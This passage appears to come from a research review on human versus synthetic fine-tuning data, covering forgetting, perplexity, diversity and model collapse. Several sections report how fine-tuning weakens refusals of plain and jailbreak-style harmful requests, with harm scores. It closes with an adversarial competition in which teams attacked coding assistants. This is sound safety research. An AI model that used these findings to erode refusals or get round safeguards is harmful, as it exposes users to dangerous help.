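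No one seems to have published a comparison of human and synthetic training data on HateCheck, but labels supplied by models may cause problems. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), three models classified HateCheck's cases from instructions alone. On replies that quote hate to object to it, Llama 3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. A classifier trained on labels from such a model would learn to treat people who object to hate as hateful.

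### What the favourable cases have in common

Synthetic data has its largest advantage over human-written data that covers a narrow range. In the inference experiment, the largest model scored three points higher when trained on synthetic data than on MultiNLI, but less than 0.1 points higher than when trained on the three existing datasets combined, one of which (WANLI) is partly synthetic. The smallest model still gained almost seven points over the combination, so a more varied baseline doesn't always close the gap.

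Coverage also matters. The hate speech study varied it while keeping the number of examples at 10,000. With one generator and five groups of people, the average F1 was 72.4. Covering all 34 groups raised it to 74.7, and using eight generators for the original five groups raised it to 76.4. The figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table, but the order is the same. Using more generators may therefore help at least as much as covering more groups.

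The effect of objective labels is harder to isolate. The favourable results in question answering and inference come from tasks with fairly definite answers, while the largest losses come from humour and sarcasm. But the humour and sarcasm tests, unlike the favourable ones, also gave human data a home advantage. Hate speech detection is subjective too, but neither RoBERTa classifier had an obvious home advantage. Human data led by 3.4 points on human text in that task, far less than the 41 points for humour, though the two gaps aren't strictly comparable because the hate speech generators were newer and more numerous. Testing the humour and sarcasm classifiers on a second human collection would show how much of their loss is due to the task being subjective.

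## Abilities and refusals that survive fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned to write Python may get worse at arithmetic or start answering harmful requests it used to refuse. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning on model-generated text often causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on human-written text. The advantage is clearest for abilities such as mathematics and for refusals of plainly harmful requests, but it does not always extend to requests written to get around a refusal.

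### Perplexity and the pull of unexpected words

The leading explanation is that language models find each other's text more predictable than human text. Perplexity measures this. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens in an answer, having seen the question and the earlier tokens, the answer's perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big).$$

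Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If the last token has a probability of only 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 3.4, which is the same average uncertainty as a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens each time. The same answer can have a different perplexity under another model.

Fine-tuning makes every token of the training answers more probable, and it pushes hardest on the tokens the model least expected. Before each token, the model scores every candidate and turns the scores into probabilities. Training pushes up the score of the token in the training answer with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The push is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01, about ten times as strong. The model uses the same weights for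 all its tasks, so a strong push towards an odd phrase in a Python solution can also change how it does arithmetic.

Schaffelder and Gatt measured how predictable different answers to the Dolly questions were to Llama 3.1 8B. Its median perplexity was 7.04 on human answers, 2.60 on answers by other models of similar size and 1.32 on its own. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 5.44, 2.11 and 1.21. Part of the gap arises because models usually generate text with settings that favour probable tokens.

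### Learning from answers by other models

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on questions with worked human solutions, then on the same questions with answers by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions covered mathematics, programming and common sense, with at most 1,000 per training set. After each run, the researchers also tested the model on tasks it had not trained on. These are the scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, after training on something else:

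| Model and training questions | Before | Human answers | GPT-4 answers | Claude answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, common sense | 41.3% | 25.8% | 46.2% | 45.7% |
| Llama 2, common sense | 35.0% | 13.2% | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| Mistral, algebra | 41.3% | 26.4% | 55.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 2, algebra | 35.0% | 36.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |
| Mistral, programming (MBPP) | 41.3% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 43.9% |
| Llama 2, programming (MBPP) | 35.0% | 32.8% | 35.1% | 33.9% |
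| Mistral, programming (HumanEval) | 41.3% | 36.3% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Llama 2, programming (HumanEval) | 35.0% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 29.6% |

Both models lost much of their arithmetic ability after training on human answers to common-sense questions, but none after training on synthetic answers. The pattern is less consistent for other training sets. Llama 2 kept its arithmetic ability after training on human algebra solutions, and lost most of it after training on HumanEval, whether the answers came from humans or GPT-4. Mistral's score rose well above its starting point, to 55%, after training on the stronger models' algebra answers, so it must have learned some mathematics from them as well as keeping what it knew.

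Ren and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's answers work better as training data because they explain more. They asked GPT-4 for step-by-step answers, which were longer than its direct ones, but the extra detail did not help. Mistral scored 30.2% on algebra after training on the direct answers and 23.9% after training on the longer ones. In another test, GPT-4 corrected the smaller models' own answers with as few changes as possible. The corrected answers were shorter than GPT-4's and more predictable to the model that had drafted them, and they worked about as well for training.

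The researchers then tried to vary perplexity alone. They had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, and sorted the results into a more predictable and a less predictable set with the same meaning. Training on the more predictable set gave the higher score in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.7 points. But in all six cases for Claude, the scores for this set are identical to those for its original answers. The researchers may therefore have compared originals with paraphrases, and a paraphrase can introduce mistakes. They also measured only how well the models learned the trained task, not what the models forgot.

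Predictable answers can still be bad training data. Mistral scored 58.6% on the common-sense questions after training only on its own correct answers, compared with 68.0% after training on human answers. Many of its correct choices were accompanied by poor reasoning.

### Forgetting with human and self-generated answers

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, removed the stronger teacher from the comparison by having each model write its own training answers. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on either MBPP (short Python problems) or MATH (competition problems), then tested each model on the other set and on GSM8K, science questions and database queries. Like relative degradation, their measure expresses each change as a share of the original score. They average it over the other tasks, and a negative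 value means a loss. Tasks on which a model already scored poorly therefore have a large influence on the average.

There were two kinds of synthetic answer. For the first, the model tried each question many times and the researchers kept correct attempts. For the second, it rephrased the human answer in its own words. The average changes on the other tasks were:

| Model and training task | Human answers | Own correct answers | Rephrased answers | Human answers, unexpected tokens masked |
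|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −38.2% | −8.1% | −3.2% | +0.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −36.7% | −1.7% | −14.1% | −2.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −34.7% | +3.1% | −5.3% | −0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14.1% | +0.3% | −1.1% | −0.3% |

After Llama was trained on 374 human-written Python solutions, its score on GSM8K fell from 72.6% to 18.5%. When Llama was trained on its own solutions instead, its score rose to 78.4%.

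Training on human answers did not always give worse results than training on a model's own answers. Based on its published scores, Mistral gained about 5% on the other tasks after training on the human MBPP solutions and lost about 1% after training on its own solutions. Gemma 2 9B, tested later, also gained almost 5% with human solutions.

Some of the drops in score may not reflect lost ability. After training on human MATH solutions, Mistral scored zero on GSM8K, which suggests that it stopped giving answers in a format the test could score. Earlier work found that a little retraining, or a suitable prompt, can bring "forgotten" abilities back. This kind of failure still leaves the user without a usable answer, but it is much easier to fix than a lost ability.

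Training on human answers also made Gemma and Llama worse at the task being taught, lowering their scores on it by between 2% and 23% in all four runs in the table. A developer would normally discard such a model or train it more gently. When the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a two-hundredth, Llama's average loss with human MBPP answers shrank from 34.7% to 1.6%, and its MBPP score rose slightly. Human answers therefore seem to need more careful settings, and the largest losses come from runs without such settings.

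### Masking the unexpected words

To test the cause of the forgetting, Wu and colleagues kept the human answers but excluded every token with a perplexity above 2.5 from the training loss, so the model was never trained to predict those tokens. The perplexity of a single token is $1/p$, so this excluded tokens with a probability below 40%, or roughly a quarter of the text. Forgetting almost disappeared, as the last column of the table shows.

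In this test, the questions and answers were the same with and without masking, so differences in correctness, length or detail between human and synthetic answers can't explain the improvement. Training a model to predict the unexpected tokens in human answers must have contributed to the forgetting.

It is harder to say how large a part. The researchers also masked other tokens, with these results for Gemma 2 2B on MBPP:

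| Tokens excluded from training | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|
| None | −38.2% |
| A random quarter | −8.6% |
| The most expected quarter | −7.9% |
| The most unexpected quarter | +0.4% |
| Only those with a perplexity above 1,000 (6% of tokens) | −2.9% |

Masking a random quarter of the tokens removed more than three-quarters of the loss, and masking the easiest tokens worked about as well. Masking the unexpected tokens instead improved the result by a further eight or nine points. Masking only the 6% of tokens that the model could hardly predict did better than masking a random 25%, so the damage seems to be concentrated in a small number of tokens. Nobody has explained why masking the easiest tokens helps so much. Perhaps this training run was unstable and almost any change would have improved it.

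Masking also left the model nearly unchanged. Wu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved during training on MBPP. For Llama, they moved 17.75 with human answers, 6.53 with its own answers and 0.55 with masked human answers. A model that barely changes has little chance to forget, so the researchers also used standard methods to restrain training on the unmasked answers until the weights moved about as little. In one such run, the weights moved 0.54 and performance on the other tasks still fell by 11%. In another, they moved 0.71 and performance fell by only 3.5%. The size of the change is therefore not the whole explanation, though the variation between these runs makes the comparison less convincing.

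The gains on the trained task were small too. With masking, Llama solved seven more of the 378 MBPP test problems. In another run, it solved five more even though the change in its weights rounded to zero, so a difference of a few problems may be noise. On MATH, its score rose from 31.4% to 33.4% with masking and to 34.4% when trained on its own answers, which is better evidence that a model can learn something new and keep its other abilities.

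The masking test does not establish that self-generated answers help only because they are predictable. Training on masked human answers and training on self-generated answers had similar effects on the other tasks, but moved the weights by very different distances. On MATH, the rephrased answers had nearly the same average perplexity as the human ones (2.11 against 2.45), yet Llama lost 1% with the rephrased answers and 14% with the human ones. The difference may depend on the number of very unexpected tokens, which an average can hide.

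### When synthetic answers also cause forgetting

Later work shows that synthetic answers do not always prevent forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on correct answers from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on other tasks, including two safety tests, fell by 28 to 39 points, depending on the task it was learning. The experiment did not test human-written answers, which might have caused even more forgetting.

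Training a model on answers it had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely avoided this. As training changes a model, its earlier answers become less typical of what it would now write, so new answers match it better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers continually, and training favours the correct ones. Llama lost at most 3.4 points on the other tasks with GRPO, a common version of reinforcement learning, and at most 7.7 with REINFORCE, an older one.

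These findings seem to conflict with the results for self-generated answers in Wu and colleagues' table, but differences in training intensity may explain this. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting with self-generated answers, but the model then scored lower on the new task. Wu and colleagues' models learned rather little, so their training may have been too light to cause much forgetting. A fair comparison of two kinds of training data should therefore measure how much a model forgets for a given gain on the new task.

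*RL's Razor* (2025) offers a more general rule. It reports that a larger shift in the model's probabilities for answers to the new task, measured by KL divergence, reliably predicts more forgetting. Perplexity fits this rule, since a model must shift its probabilities further to imitate answers it finds unlikely. However, Chen and colleagues found that the rule did not always hold in their experiments.

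A developer can also use self-generated text to protect a model without replacing the training answers. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had a model generate ordinary text before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they penalised it whenever its predictions on that text moved away from the original ones:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new task}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}.$$

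The first term rewards learning the new task, the second penalises changed predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The researchers tried this while training a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The penalty almost completely prevented drops in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. They did not test refusals.

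The source of the extra text mattered less than how it was used. The penalty worked equally well with text from another developer's training collection. Training the model to predict that text instead made forgetting worse than adding no text, perhaps because the model then had two unfamiliar kinds of text to learn. A very small model that has already trained on a great deal of text may have no spare capacity for new knowledge, in which case it can't learn new material without forgetting old material, even with a strong penalty.

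Developers have started to use such methods. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture that includes the original model's outputs and some of its training data. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the correct answers as the training text and guides training with the model's predictions, made with extra context, which avoids the need to generate new answers.

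### Refusals of plain and harder requests

Schaffelder and Gatt studied whether the same advantage holds for refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the Dolly questions, with answers from people, from one Llama 3.1 model (single-source) or from four different models of similar size (multi-source). For the 70B model, they also varied the size of the models that generated the answers. Small models had about 7 to 10 billion parameters, medium ones had 70 to 123 billion, and the large ones whose size is known had more than 400 billion.

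They then tested the models on 886 plain harmful requests and on 1,120 harder prompts designed to get around refusals. Another copy of Llama 3.1 70B rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (detailed and clearly harmful), and separately rated its quality from 1 to 5. The average scores were:

| Model and training answers | Harm, plain requests | Harm, harder prompts | Quality, harder prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
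| 8B, no fine-tuning | 1.18 | 2.46 | 4.46 |
| 8B, human | 3.11 | 3.24 | 2.70 |
| 8B, single-source, small | 1.27 | 3.54 | 4.39 |
| 8B, multi-source, small | 1.21 | 3.31 | 4.10 |
| 70B, no fine-tuning | 1.31 | 1.56 | 3.56 |
| 70B, human | 2.21 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| 70B, single-source, small | 1.48 | 3.39 | 4.30 |
| 70B, single-source, medium | 1.33 | 1.84 | 3.69 |
| 70B, single-source, large | 1.26 | 2.13 | 3.69 |
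| 70B, multi-source, small | 1.17 | 2.51 | 3.81 |
| 70B, multi-source, medium | 1.30 | 2.10 | 3.69 |
| 70B, multi-source, large | 1.36 | 2.94 | 4.16 |

On plain requests, human data raised the harm score by 1.93 points for the 8B model and 0.90 for the 70B model, while synthetic data raised it by an average of 0.06 and 0.01. The share of the 8B model's answers with a harm score of 4 or 5 was about 1% before fine-tuning, 47% after training on human answers and 2% to 4% after training on synthetic ones. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human answers changed the model's outputs more and so disrupted its safety training, which is consistent with the perplexity explanation.

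The results on the harder prompts do not fit that explanation. The 8B model did worst after training on its own answers, the most predictable text for it, and slightly better after training on human answers. The 70B model did worst after training on answers from the 8B version of the same model. The questions in Dolly are mostly harmless, so any full set of answers to them may teach a model to answer whatever it receives. That habit could matter more when a prompt hides its purpose, but this explanation is only a guess.

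Models trained on synthetic data also wrote more useful answers when they complied. Schaffelder and Gatt count an answer as especially dangerous if it scores at least 4 for both harm and quality. Their published shares imply that about 35% of the 8B model's answers to harder prompts met this standard before any fine-tuning. The share rose to about 57% after the model trained on its own answers and 46% after multi-source training, but fell to 20% after training on human answers. By this measure, human data made the model less dangerous on these prompts because it made the answers worse. The quality scores may exaggerate the difference, since the judge was a Llama model and could have favored text in its own style.

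Answers from several small generators did less damage to the 70B model than answers from one (2.51 against 3.39 on harder prompts). With medium and large generators, answers from several did more damage than answers from one, at 2.10 against 1.84 and 2.94 against 2.13 respectively. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest, but did not test, that large models each have consistent safeguards of their own, and that mixing their answers gives the trained model conflicting signals.

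The four generators also differ in company, safety training and style, as the researchers point out, so the effect may come from a particular model rather than from variety itself. The harder prompts are versions of only 40 different requests, so small differences between the scores are unreliable.

### Other evidence on refusals

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, got a more favourable result for self-generated answers. They introduced the rephrasing method that Wu and colleagues later used, and tried it on Llama 2 7B with several collections, including Dolly. These are the shares of harmful requests that got a safe response:

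| Training data | Plain requests | Harder requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.8% | 88.9% |
| Dolly, human answers | 81.7% | 26.5% |
| Dolly, rephrased by the model | 96.4% | 72.7% |
| Alpaca, answers by another model | 86.5% | 52.7% |
| Alpaca, rephrased by the model | 96.2% | 86.2% |

Yang and colleagues found that rephrasing protected refusals of both plain and harder requests, whereas in Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment the 8B model's own answers protected only refusals of plain ones. Yang and colleagues used 2,000 Dolly examples instead of nearly the whole collection, and they gave their model the human answer to rephrase. They also used an older model, different harmful requests and a keyword search to recognise refusals. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The Alpaca results show again that a model can lose refusals by training on another model's answers,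 but they can't be compared directly with the Dolly results because the questions differ.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task may do less harm. Wu and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B refused 98.5% of harmful requests before training on Python solutions written by humans and 98.8% afterwards. They take this as evidence that refusals can survive even when other abilities do not. But beside that result they list a loss of only 1.7% on other tasks, so they seem to have tested a gently trained copy rather than the one that lost 38%.

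Schaffelder and Gatt tested only one model family and one method, low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They note that this may limit how much a model changes. But low-rank fine-tuning does not reliably prevent forgetting. When Wu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on human MBPP answers, the performance losses were similar with low-rank fine-tuning (38%) and with training of all the weights (32%). In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, the model learned less and forgot more with low-rank fine-tuning than with training of all the weights. Nobody seems to have compared the effects of human and synthetic answers on refusals using both methods.

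## Why the two kinds of data differ and what narrows the gap

Researchers often attribute the differences between human and synthetic training data to "quality", a word that covers at least three properties. Correctness is the share of examples with the right label or answer. Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another. The third is the presence of hard cases, which a model would probably get wrong if it had not trained on similar examples.

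A training set can have correct labels, diverse examples or hard cases without having all three. A thousand copies of "Thanks, this looks good", all labelled "civil", are correctly labelled but not diverse. A thousand differently worded thank-yous are diverse but easy to classify. A politely worded insult labelled "uncivil" is a hard case, and a generator asked for uncivil comments may rarely write one.

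Each property could affect robustness in a different way. Wrong labels teach the model a wrong rule. Narrow wording leaves it unprepared for other ways of saying the same thing. Without hard cases, many rules fit the training data equally well, as in the number line example, where the generator produced only 3 and −3.

### Correctness

Researchers measure correctness by having people check a sample of examples or by comparing each answer with a trusted reference. Correctness is the easiest of the three properties to test by intervention, because a researcher can correct the labels without changing the text. Relabelling clearly improved the models trained on Bartolo and colleagues' generated questions and on the Falsesum summaries. The evidence linking correctness to robustness is therefore more than correlational, although the trained models may also have gained some skill from the models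 that did the relabelling.

Data with many wrong labels can still help, as Sinha and colleagues found with their mostly mislabelled imitations of human attacks.

### Diversity of wording and meaning

Schaffelder and Gatt measured the diversity of human and synthetic answers to the Dolly questions in several ways:

| Measure | Human answers | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 78.5 | 243.2 |
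| Lexical diversity | 89.15 | 79.60 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.971 | 0.951 |
| Vocabulary growth ($\beta$) | 0.618 | 0.531 to 0.576 |

Lexical diversity is based on self-BLEU, which applies the BLEU score to texts from the same source. It measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the others, and the diversity score is

$$100\times(1-\text{self-BLEU}).$$

For example, the sentences "the patch looks good" and "the patch looks risky" share three of four single words, two of three two-word sequences and one of two three-word sequences. These shares average 0.64, so the diversity score is 36.

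The gap between 89 and 80 is hard to interpret. Schaffelder and Gatt describe the score as a comparison of each answer with the rest of the collection, but their table labels the same human figure as diversity within individual answers. If the label is right, length affects the score, because an answer three times as long has more room for repetition. The synthetic figure of 79.60 is also lower than the averages for small, medium and large generators (82.3, 80.3 and 82.0), perhaps because it counts Llama's answers more than once. The generators' scores differ from each other about as much as they differ from the human score, with Gemma 2 9B at 86.5 and Llama 3.1 8B at 75.8.

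Semantic diversity is the average distance between the lists of numbers a language model produces for the texts. The small gap is unsurprising because the people and the models answered the same questions.

Vocabulary growth comes from Heaps' law, which says that the number of distinct words $V$ in a text of $n$ tokens is roughly

$$V(n)=K\,n^{\beta}.$$

The constant $K$ sets the starting level and $\beta$ sets how quickly new words keep appearing. Doubling the amount of human text multiplies the vocabulary by $2^{0.618}$, a 53% increase. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a $\beta$ of 0.551, the increase is 47%. According to the fitted curves, a million tokens of human answers would contain about 64,000 distinct words, compared with 43,000 for Llama's.

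But a developer who replaces human answers with synthetic ones usually keeps the number of questions the same, not the number of tokens. Llama's answers to the 13,500 training questions total about 3.3 million tokens, and the human answers about 1.1 million. If the curves hold at those sizes, Llama's set would have the larger vocabulary, about 84,000 words to 66,000. Which set is more diverse then depends on whether one compares equal amounts of text or equal numbers of examples.

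None of these measures takes account of labels, so they provide limited evidence about shortcuts. GPT-4's inference data was a problem because "swimming" nearly always appeared with the label "contradiction". If the word had been just as common but spread evenly over the three labels, the text would have been as repetitive, but the word would not have helped a model predict the label. The diversity figures, like the entropy figures for attacked comments, describe the texts but don't show whether low diversity makes a trained model fail.

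### Errors and low diversity as rival causes

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Regurgitative Training*, tested whether errors or low diversity make synthetic data worse. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to translate German into English, using 5,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The German sentences stayed the same, but the English versions came from the official human translations, GPT-3.5 itself, GPT-4 or Llama 2. They scored each fine-tuned model by BLEU on 10,000 other sentences from the same proceedings.

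| | Human | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU of the training translations | – | 0.343 | 0.345 | 0.242 |
| Similarity in meaning to the human translation | – | 0.805 | 0.806 | 0.751 |
| Human words missing even as synonyms | – | 21,836 | 21,619 | 27,962 |
| Distinct words | 14,604 | 13,690 | 13,731 | 13,081 |
| Self-BLEU (higher means less diverse) | 0.105 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.113 |
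| Effect of fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 | Largest gain | No significant change | Slight gain | Clear loss |

Llama 2's translations were much further from the human translations than GPT-4's were, but no more repetitive, as measured by self-BLEU. Their higher error rate is therefore a more likely reason than repetition that they made GPT-3.5 worse.

The advantage of human translations over GPT-4's is harder to explain, because GPT-4's were both less diverse and, by these measures, less accurate. The measures also treat the human translation as correct by definition, so a good translation in a different style scores lower. A model that learned that style also scores lower when it is tested on more of the Parliament's own translations. Part of the human data's lead may therefore come from GPT-3.5 learning the style of the Parliament's translators. It is unsurprising that GPT-3.5 did not improve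 when trained on its own translations, since they contained little that was new to it.

Zhang and colleagues call their evidence on causes suggestive, and that seems right. They compared four sets of translations that differ in several ways at once, so their evidence for the link to diversity is correlational. They also measured performance only on ordinary sentences.

A repeat of the experiment used small translation models trained from scratch, one on 50,000 sentence pairs and a stronger one on 500,000. The stronger model did slightly worse when trained further on its own output than on human translations. But the weaker model did better with the stronger model's translations than with human ones for the first 190,000 examples. Its progress on the stronger model's translations levelled off at around 300,000 examples, after which human data gave better results. More regular translations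 may be easier for a weak model to imitate, so low diversity may help early in training.

### Three remedies

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using synthetic translations better. The first is to start with the most accurate translations. For GPT-3.5, they trained a separate model to predict each translation's BLEU score and ranked the translations by that prediction. For the small models, they ranked translations by the model's confidence when generating them. The gains were small for GPT-3.5. The weaker of the small models improved noticeably, mostly when it had used about a third of the data, but the better one did not improve consistently.

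The second remedy mixes the output of several generators. The third trains a classifier to tell human from synthetic translations, then uses the synthetic ones it rates most human-like first. This ranking helped GPT-3.5 when the translations came from Llama 2 or GPT-3.5 itself, but not when they came from GPT-4, whose text was hardest for the classifier to recognise. With the better small model, the ranked data worked about as well as human data, and sometimes slightly better, for more than 20 batches of 10,000.

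In the GPT-3.5 experiments, ranking changed only the order of the data, because every model had used all 5,000 translations by the end. The earlier batches are a better test of selection. The rankings also needed a lot of human data. To rank 5,000 synthetic translations, the researchers used 150,000 human ones to build and test the BLEU predictor and 75,000 for the classifier. A developer who had those could simply train on them. (Ranking by the model's own confidence needs no human translations.)

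### Mixing several generators

Mixing text from equally accurate generators comes closest to a direct test of diversity. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of translations by GPT-4 and Llama 2, the result fell between those from training on each generator's translations alone. A mixture from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were about equally accurate, did as well as GPT-4's translations alone, or slightly better with twice as much data.

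The best result came from mixing translations from GPT-3.5 and the better small model, whose BLEU scores differed by less than 0.3%. Training on the mixture worked better than training on either source alone. The mixture matched human data of the same size and beat it when twice as large. Errors can hardly explain the improvement, so diversity or some other difference between the two sources must have helped. However, the result covers only translation scores.

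Schaffelder and Gatt did look at robustness. In their mixed sets, four models each answered a quarter of the Dolly questions, so the number of examples stayed the same. The first two measures below are new, and the harm scores are those for prompts designed to get around refusals:

| Model and training answers | Perplexity on human answers | Lexical diversity of its answers | Harm, harder prompts |
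|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no fine-tuning | 8.33 | 75.1 | 2.46 |
| 8B, its own answers | 11.04 | 73.1 | 3.54 |
| 8B, four small generators | 6.88 | 75.5 | 3.31 |
| 8B, human | 4.34 | 76.6 | 3.24 |
| 70B, no fine-tuning | 5.94 | 78.1 | 1.56 |
| 70B, one large generator | 5.71 | 77.5 | 2.13 |
| 70B, four large generators | 4.86 | 78.8 | 2.94 |
| 70B, human | 3.68 | 80.6 | 2.96 |

Mixing generators made both models better at predicting human text. It also made their answers slightly more varied, by one to two and a half points, but only two of the four comparisons between one generator and several were statistically significant. Another measure of variety, which compared 100 answers with each other, gave a different order for the 8B model, with the most variety before fine-tuning and the least after training on human answers.

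The harm score falls as diversity rises among the fine-tuned 8B models, but it rises with diversity among the 70B models in the table. Training on varied answers therefore does not reliably preserve a model's refusals. The generators also differ in safety training and style, so even the benefits of mixing may not come from diversity itself.

The hate speech classifiers in *PersonaHate* improved when the training examples came from eight generators instead of one, but this may be because some of the added generators were better.

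### Model collapse

Low diversity is a greater concern when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. Rare cases can then disappear permanently, which is one meaning of "model collapse".

Suppose that one comment in 100 is sarcastic and that a generator reproduces this share exactly. If it writes 100 comments to train the next model, the chance that none is sarcastic is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A model trained on such a set gets no examples of sarcasm, so its own output can't provide any for the model after it. With 1,000 comments, the chance of losing sarcasm this way is negligible, but rare cases can also disappear because of how models choose words. Schaffelder and Gatt used a common setting that limits the generator to the smallest set of most probable words that together account for at least 90% of the probability. If three words have probabilities of 70%, 25%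 and 5%, the third never appears, however much text the generator writes.

The best-known study is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). In Schaffelder and Gatt's summary, it found that models repeatedly fine-tuned on their own output gradually lose the ability to predict human text. In *Model collapse does not mean what you think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) object to how researchers use the term "model collapse", which has had several definitions that sometimes conflict. Their objection is to the use of the term, so it is compatible with the effect the first paper reports. The definition matters for fine-tuning because a loss of rare cases could begin in a single round, but a single-round experiment cannot show performance that keeps getting worse from one generation to the next.

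Nearly all the experiments that compare human and synthetic data involve only one round of training. The trained model has usually learned from a huge amount of human text in pre-training, and nobody trains a successor on its mistakes. The effect of one round can be mild. In Schaffelder and Gatt's experiments, the 70B model's perplexity on human answers barely changed after it trained on its own answers (from 5.94 to 5.86), although the 8B model's rose from 8.33 to 11.04, which resembles the start of a collapse.

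Developers can also keep human data in the training set. Zhang and colleagues cite Bertrand and colleagues (2023), who found that collapse is avoidable if the share of real data is high enough and the generator imitates real data well enough. They also cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who propose adding each model generation's output to the earlier data instead of replacing that data.

### The proportion of human data

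The amount of human data needed may depend on the quality of the synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their small translation models on datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the translations were its own. For the weaker model, every increase in the synthetic share lowered the BLEU score. The better model's translations were nearly as useful as human ones. More human data generally helped it too, but the differences were small enough for random variation to hide the pattern.

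Those scores are for ordinary sentences, and the best proportion for robustness could differ. In the image experiments by Gowal and colleagues, a small share of very blurry generated images improved robust accuracy and a large share reduced it. In question answering, Bartolo and colleagues trained one model on about 2.7 synthetic questions for every human one and another on about 15. Both were harder to fool than the model trained on human questions alone, so a large majority of synthetic examples need not reduce robustness if the model also trains on human ones. The order may matter, because the models trained on the human questions last.

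Stacey and colleagues replaced at most 15% of their human inference pairs with generated ones. Even this small share helped some models and hurt others, which suggests that no single proportion is best.

### Altered examples as hard cases

Researchers usually identify hard cases by testing a model on them, so an example that is hard for one model may be easy for another. The best evidence that hard cases matter comes from experiments in question answering and natural language inference. In both, training on a generator's output helped much more when the generator imitated attacks written by people than when the same generator imitated ordinary examples.

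A cheaper method is to alter ordinary examples automatically. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned six code models on about 30,000 programming tasks with solutions, and fine-tuned other copies on altered versions of the same tasks. (Two of the six are the same model at different numerical precision.) They then tested all of them on 161 programming problems in original and altered form:

| | Original problems solved | Altered problems solved | Mean relative degradation |
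|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning on altered tasks | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which involved no altered tasks, produced by far the largest improvement. Training on altered tasks reduced the mean relative degradation by another 4.6 points, but it raised the share of altered problems solved by only half a point, less than one problem in 161. Relative degradation also falls when a model does worse on the original problems. Based on the average scores, this accounts for nearly two-thirds of the further reduction, and solving more altered problems accounts for only about a third.

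The results behind these averages varied by model. With altered training data, CodeLlama 7B's score on altered problems rose from 25.4% to 29.3%, though the gain may be due to chance. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the models, fell from 45.2% to 42.4%.

The way the researchers altered the tasks helps explain the modest effect. They used nine automatic edits, including typos, changes in capitalization, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into another language and back. They applied these at random places in the task description and never changed the code. They did not search for edits that misled a particular model, so many of the altered tasks were probably not hard for a model that had learned to follow instructions.

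Some edits may also change the task. In one published example, the original task is to check whether a list contains two numbers closer together than a threshold. The altered version is to check that "any two numbers are closer together" than the threshold, which could mean every pair. The worked examples in the problem show which meaning is intended, but a model that follows the new wording literally would write the wrong program. Two of the researchers reviewed the altered datasets, so presumably most of the edits were sound.

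Liu and colleagues also varied the share of altered tasks in training from 10% to 100%. A share of 50% to 70% gave the best balance between original and altered problems, though robustness did not rise steadily with the share. Doubling the size of the training set helped four of the six models, but tripling it usually added nothing. They did not compare human-written with synthetic data. One of their sample solutions begins like a chat model's reply, so even the ordinary training set may be at least partly synthetic.

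### Competing teams as generators

A competition can produce hard cases that random edits miss, because the attackers see what works and change their methods. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon held on the security of coding assistants. Five university teams built programs that tried to get insecure code or help with cyberattacks, and five others built assistants that tried to be useful without providing either. Four tournaments between the programs and the assistants produced 19,683 usable conversations of up to five exchanges each.

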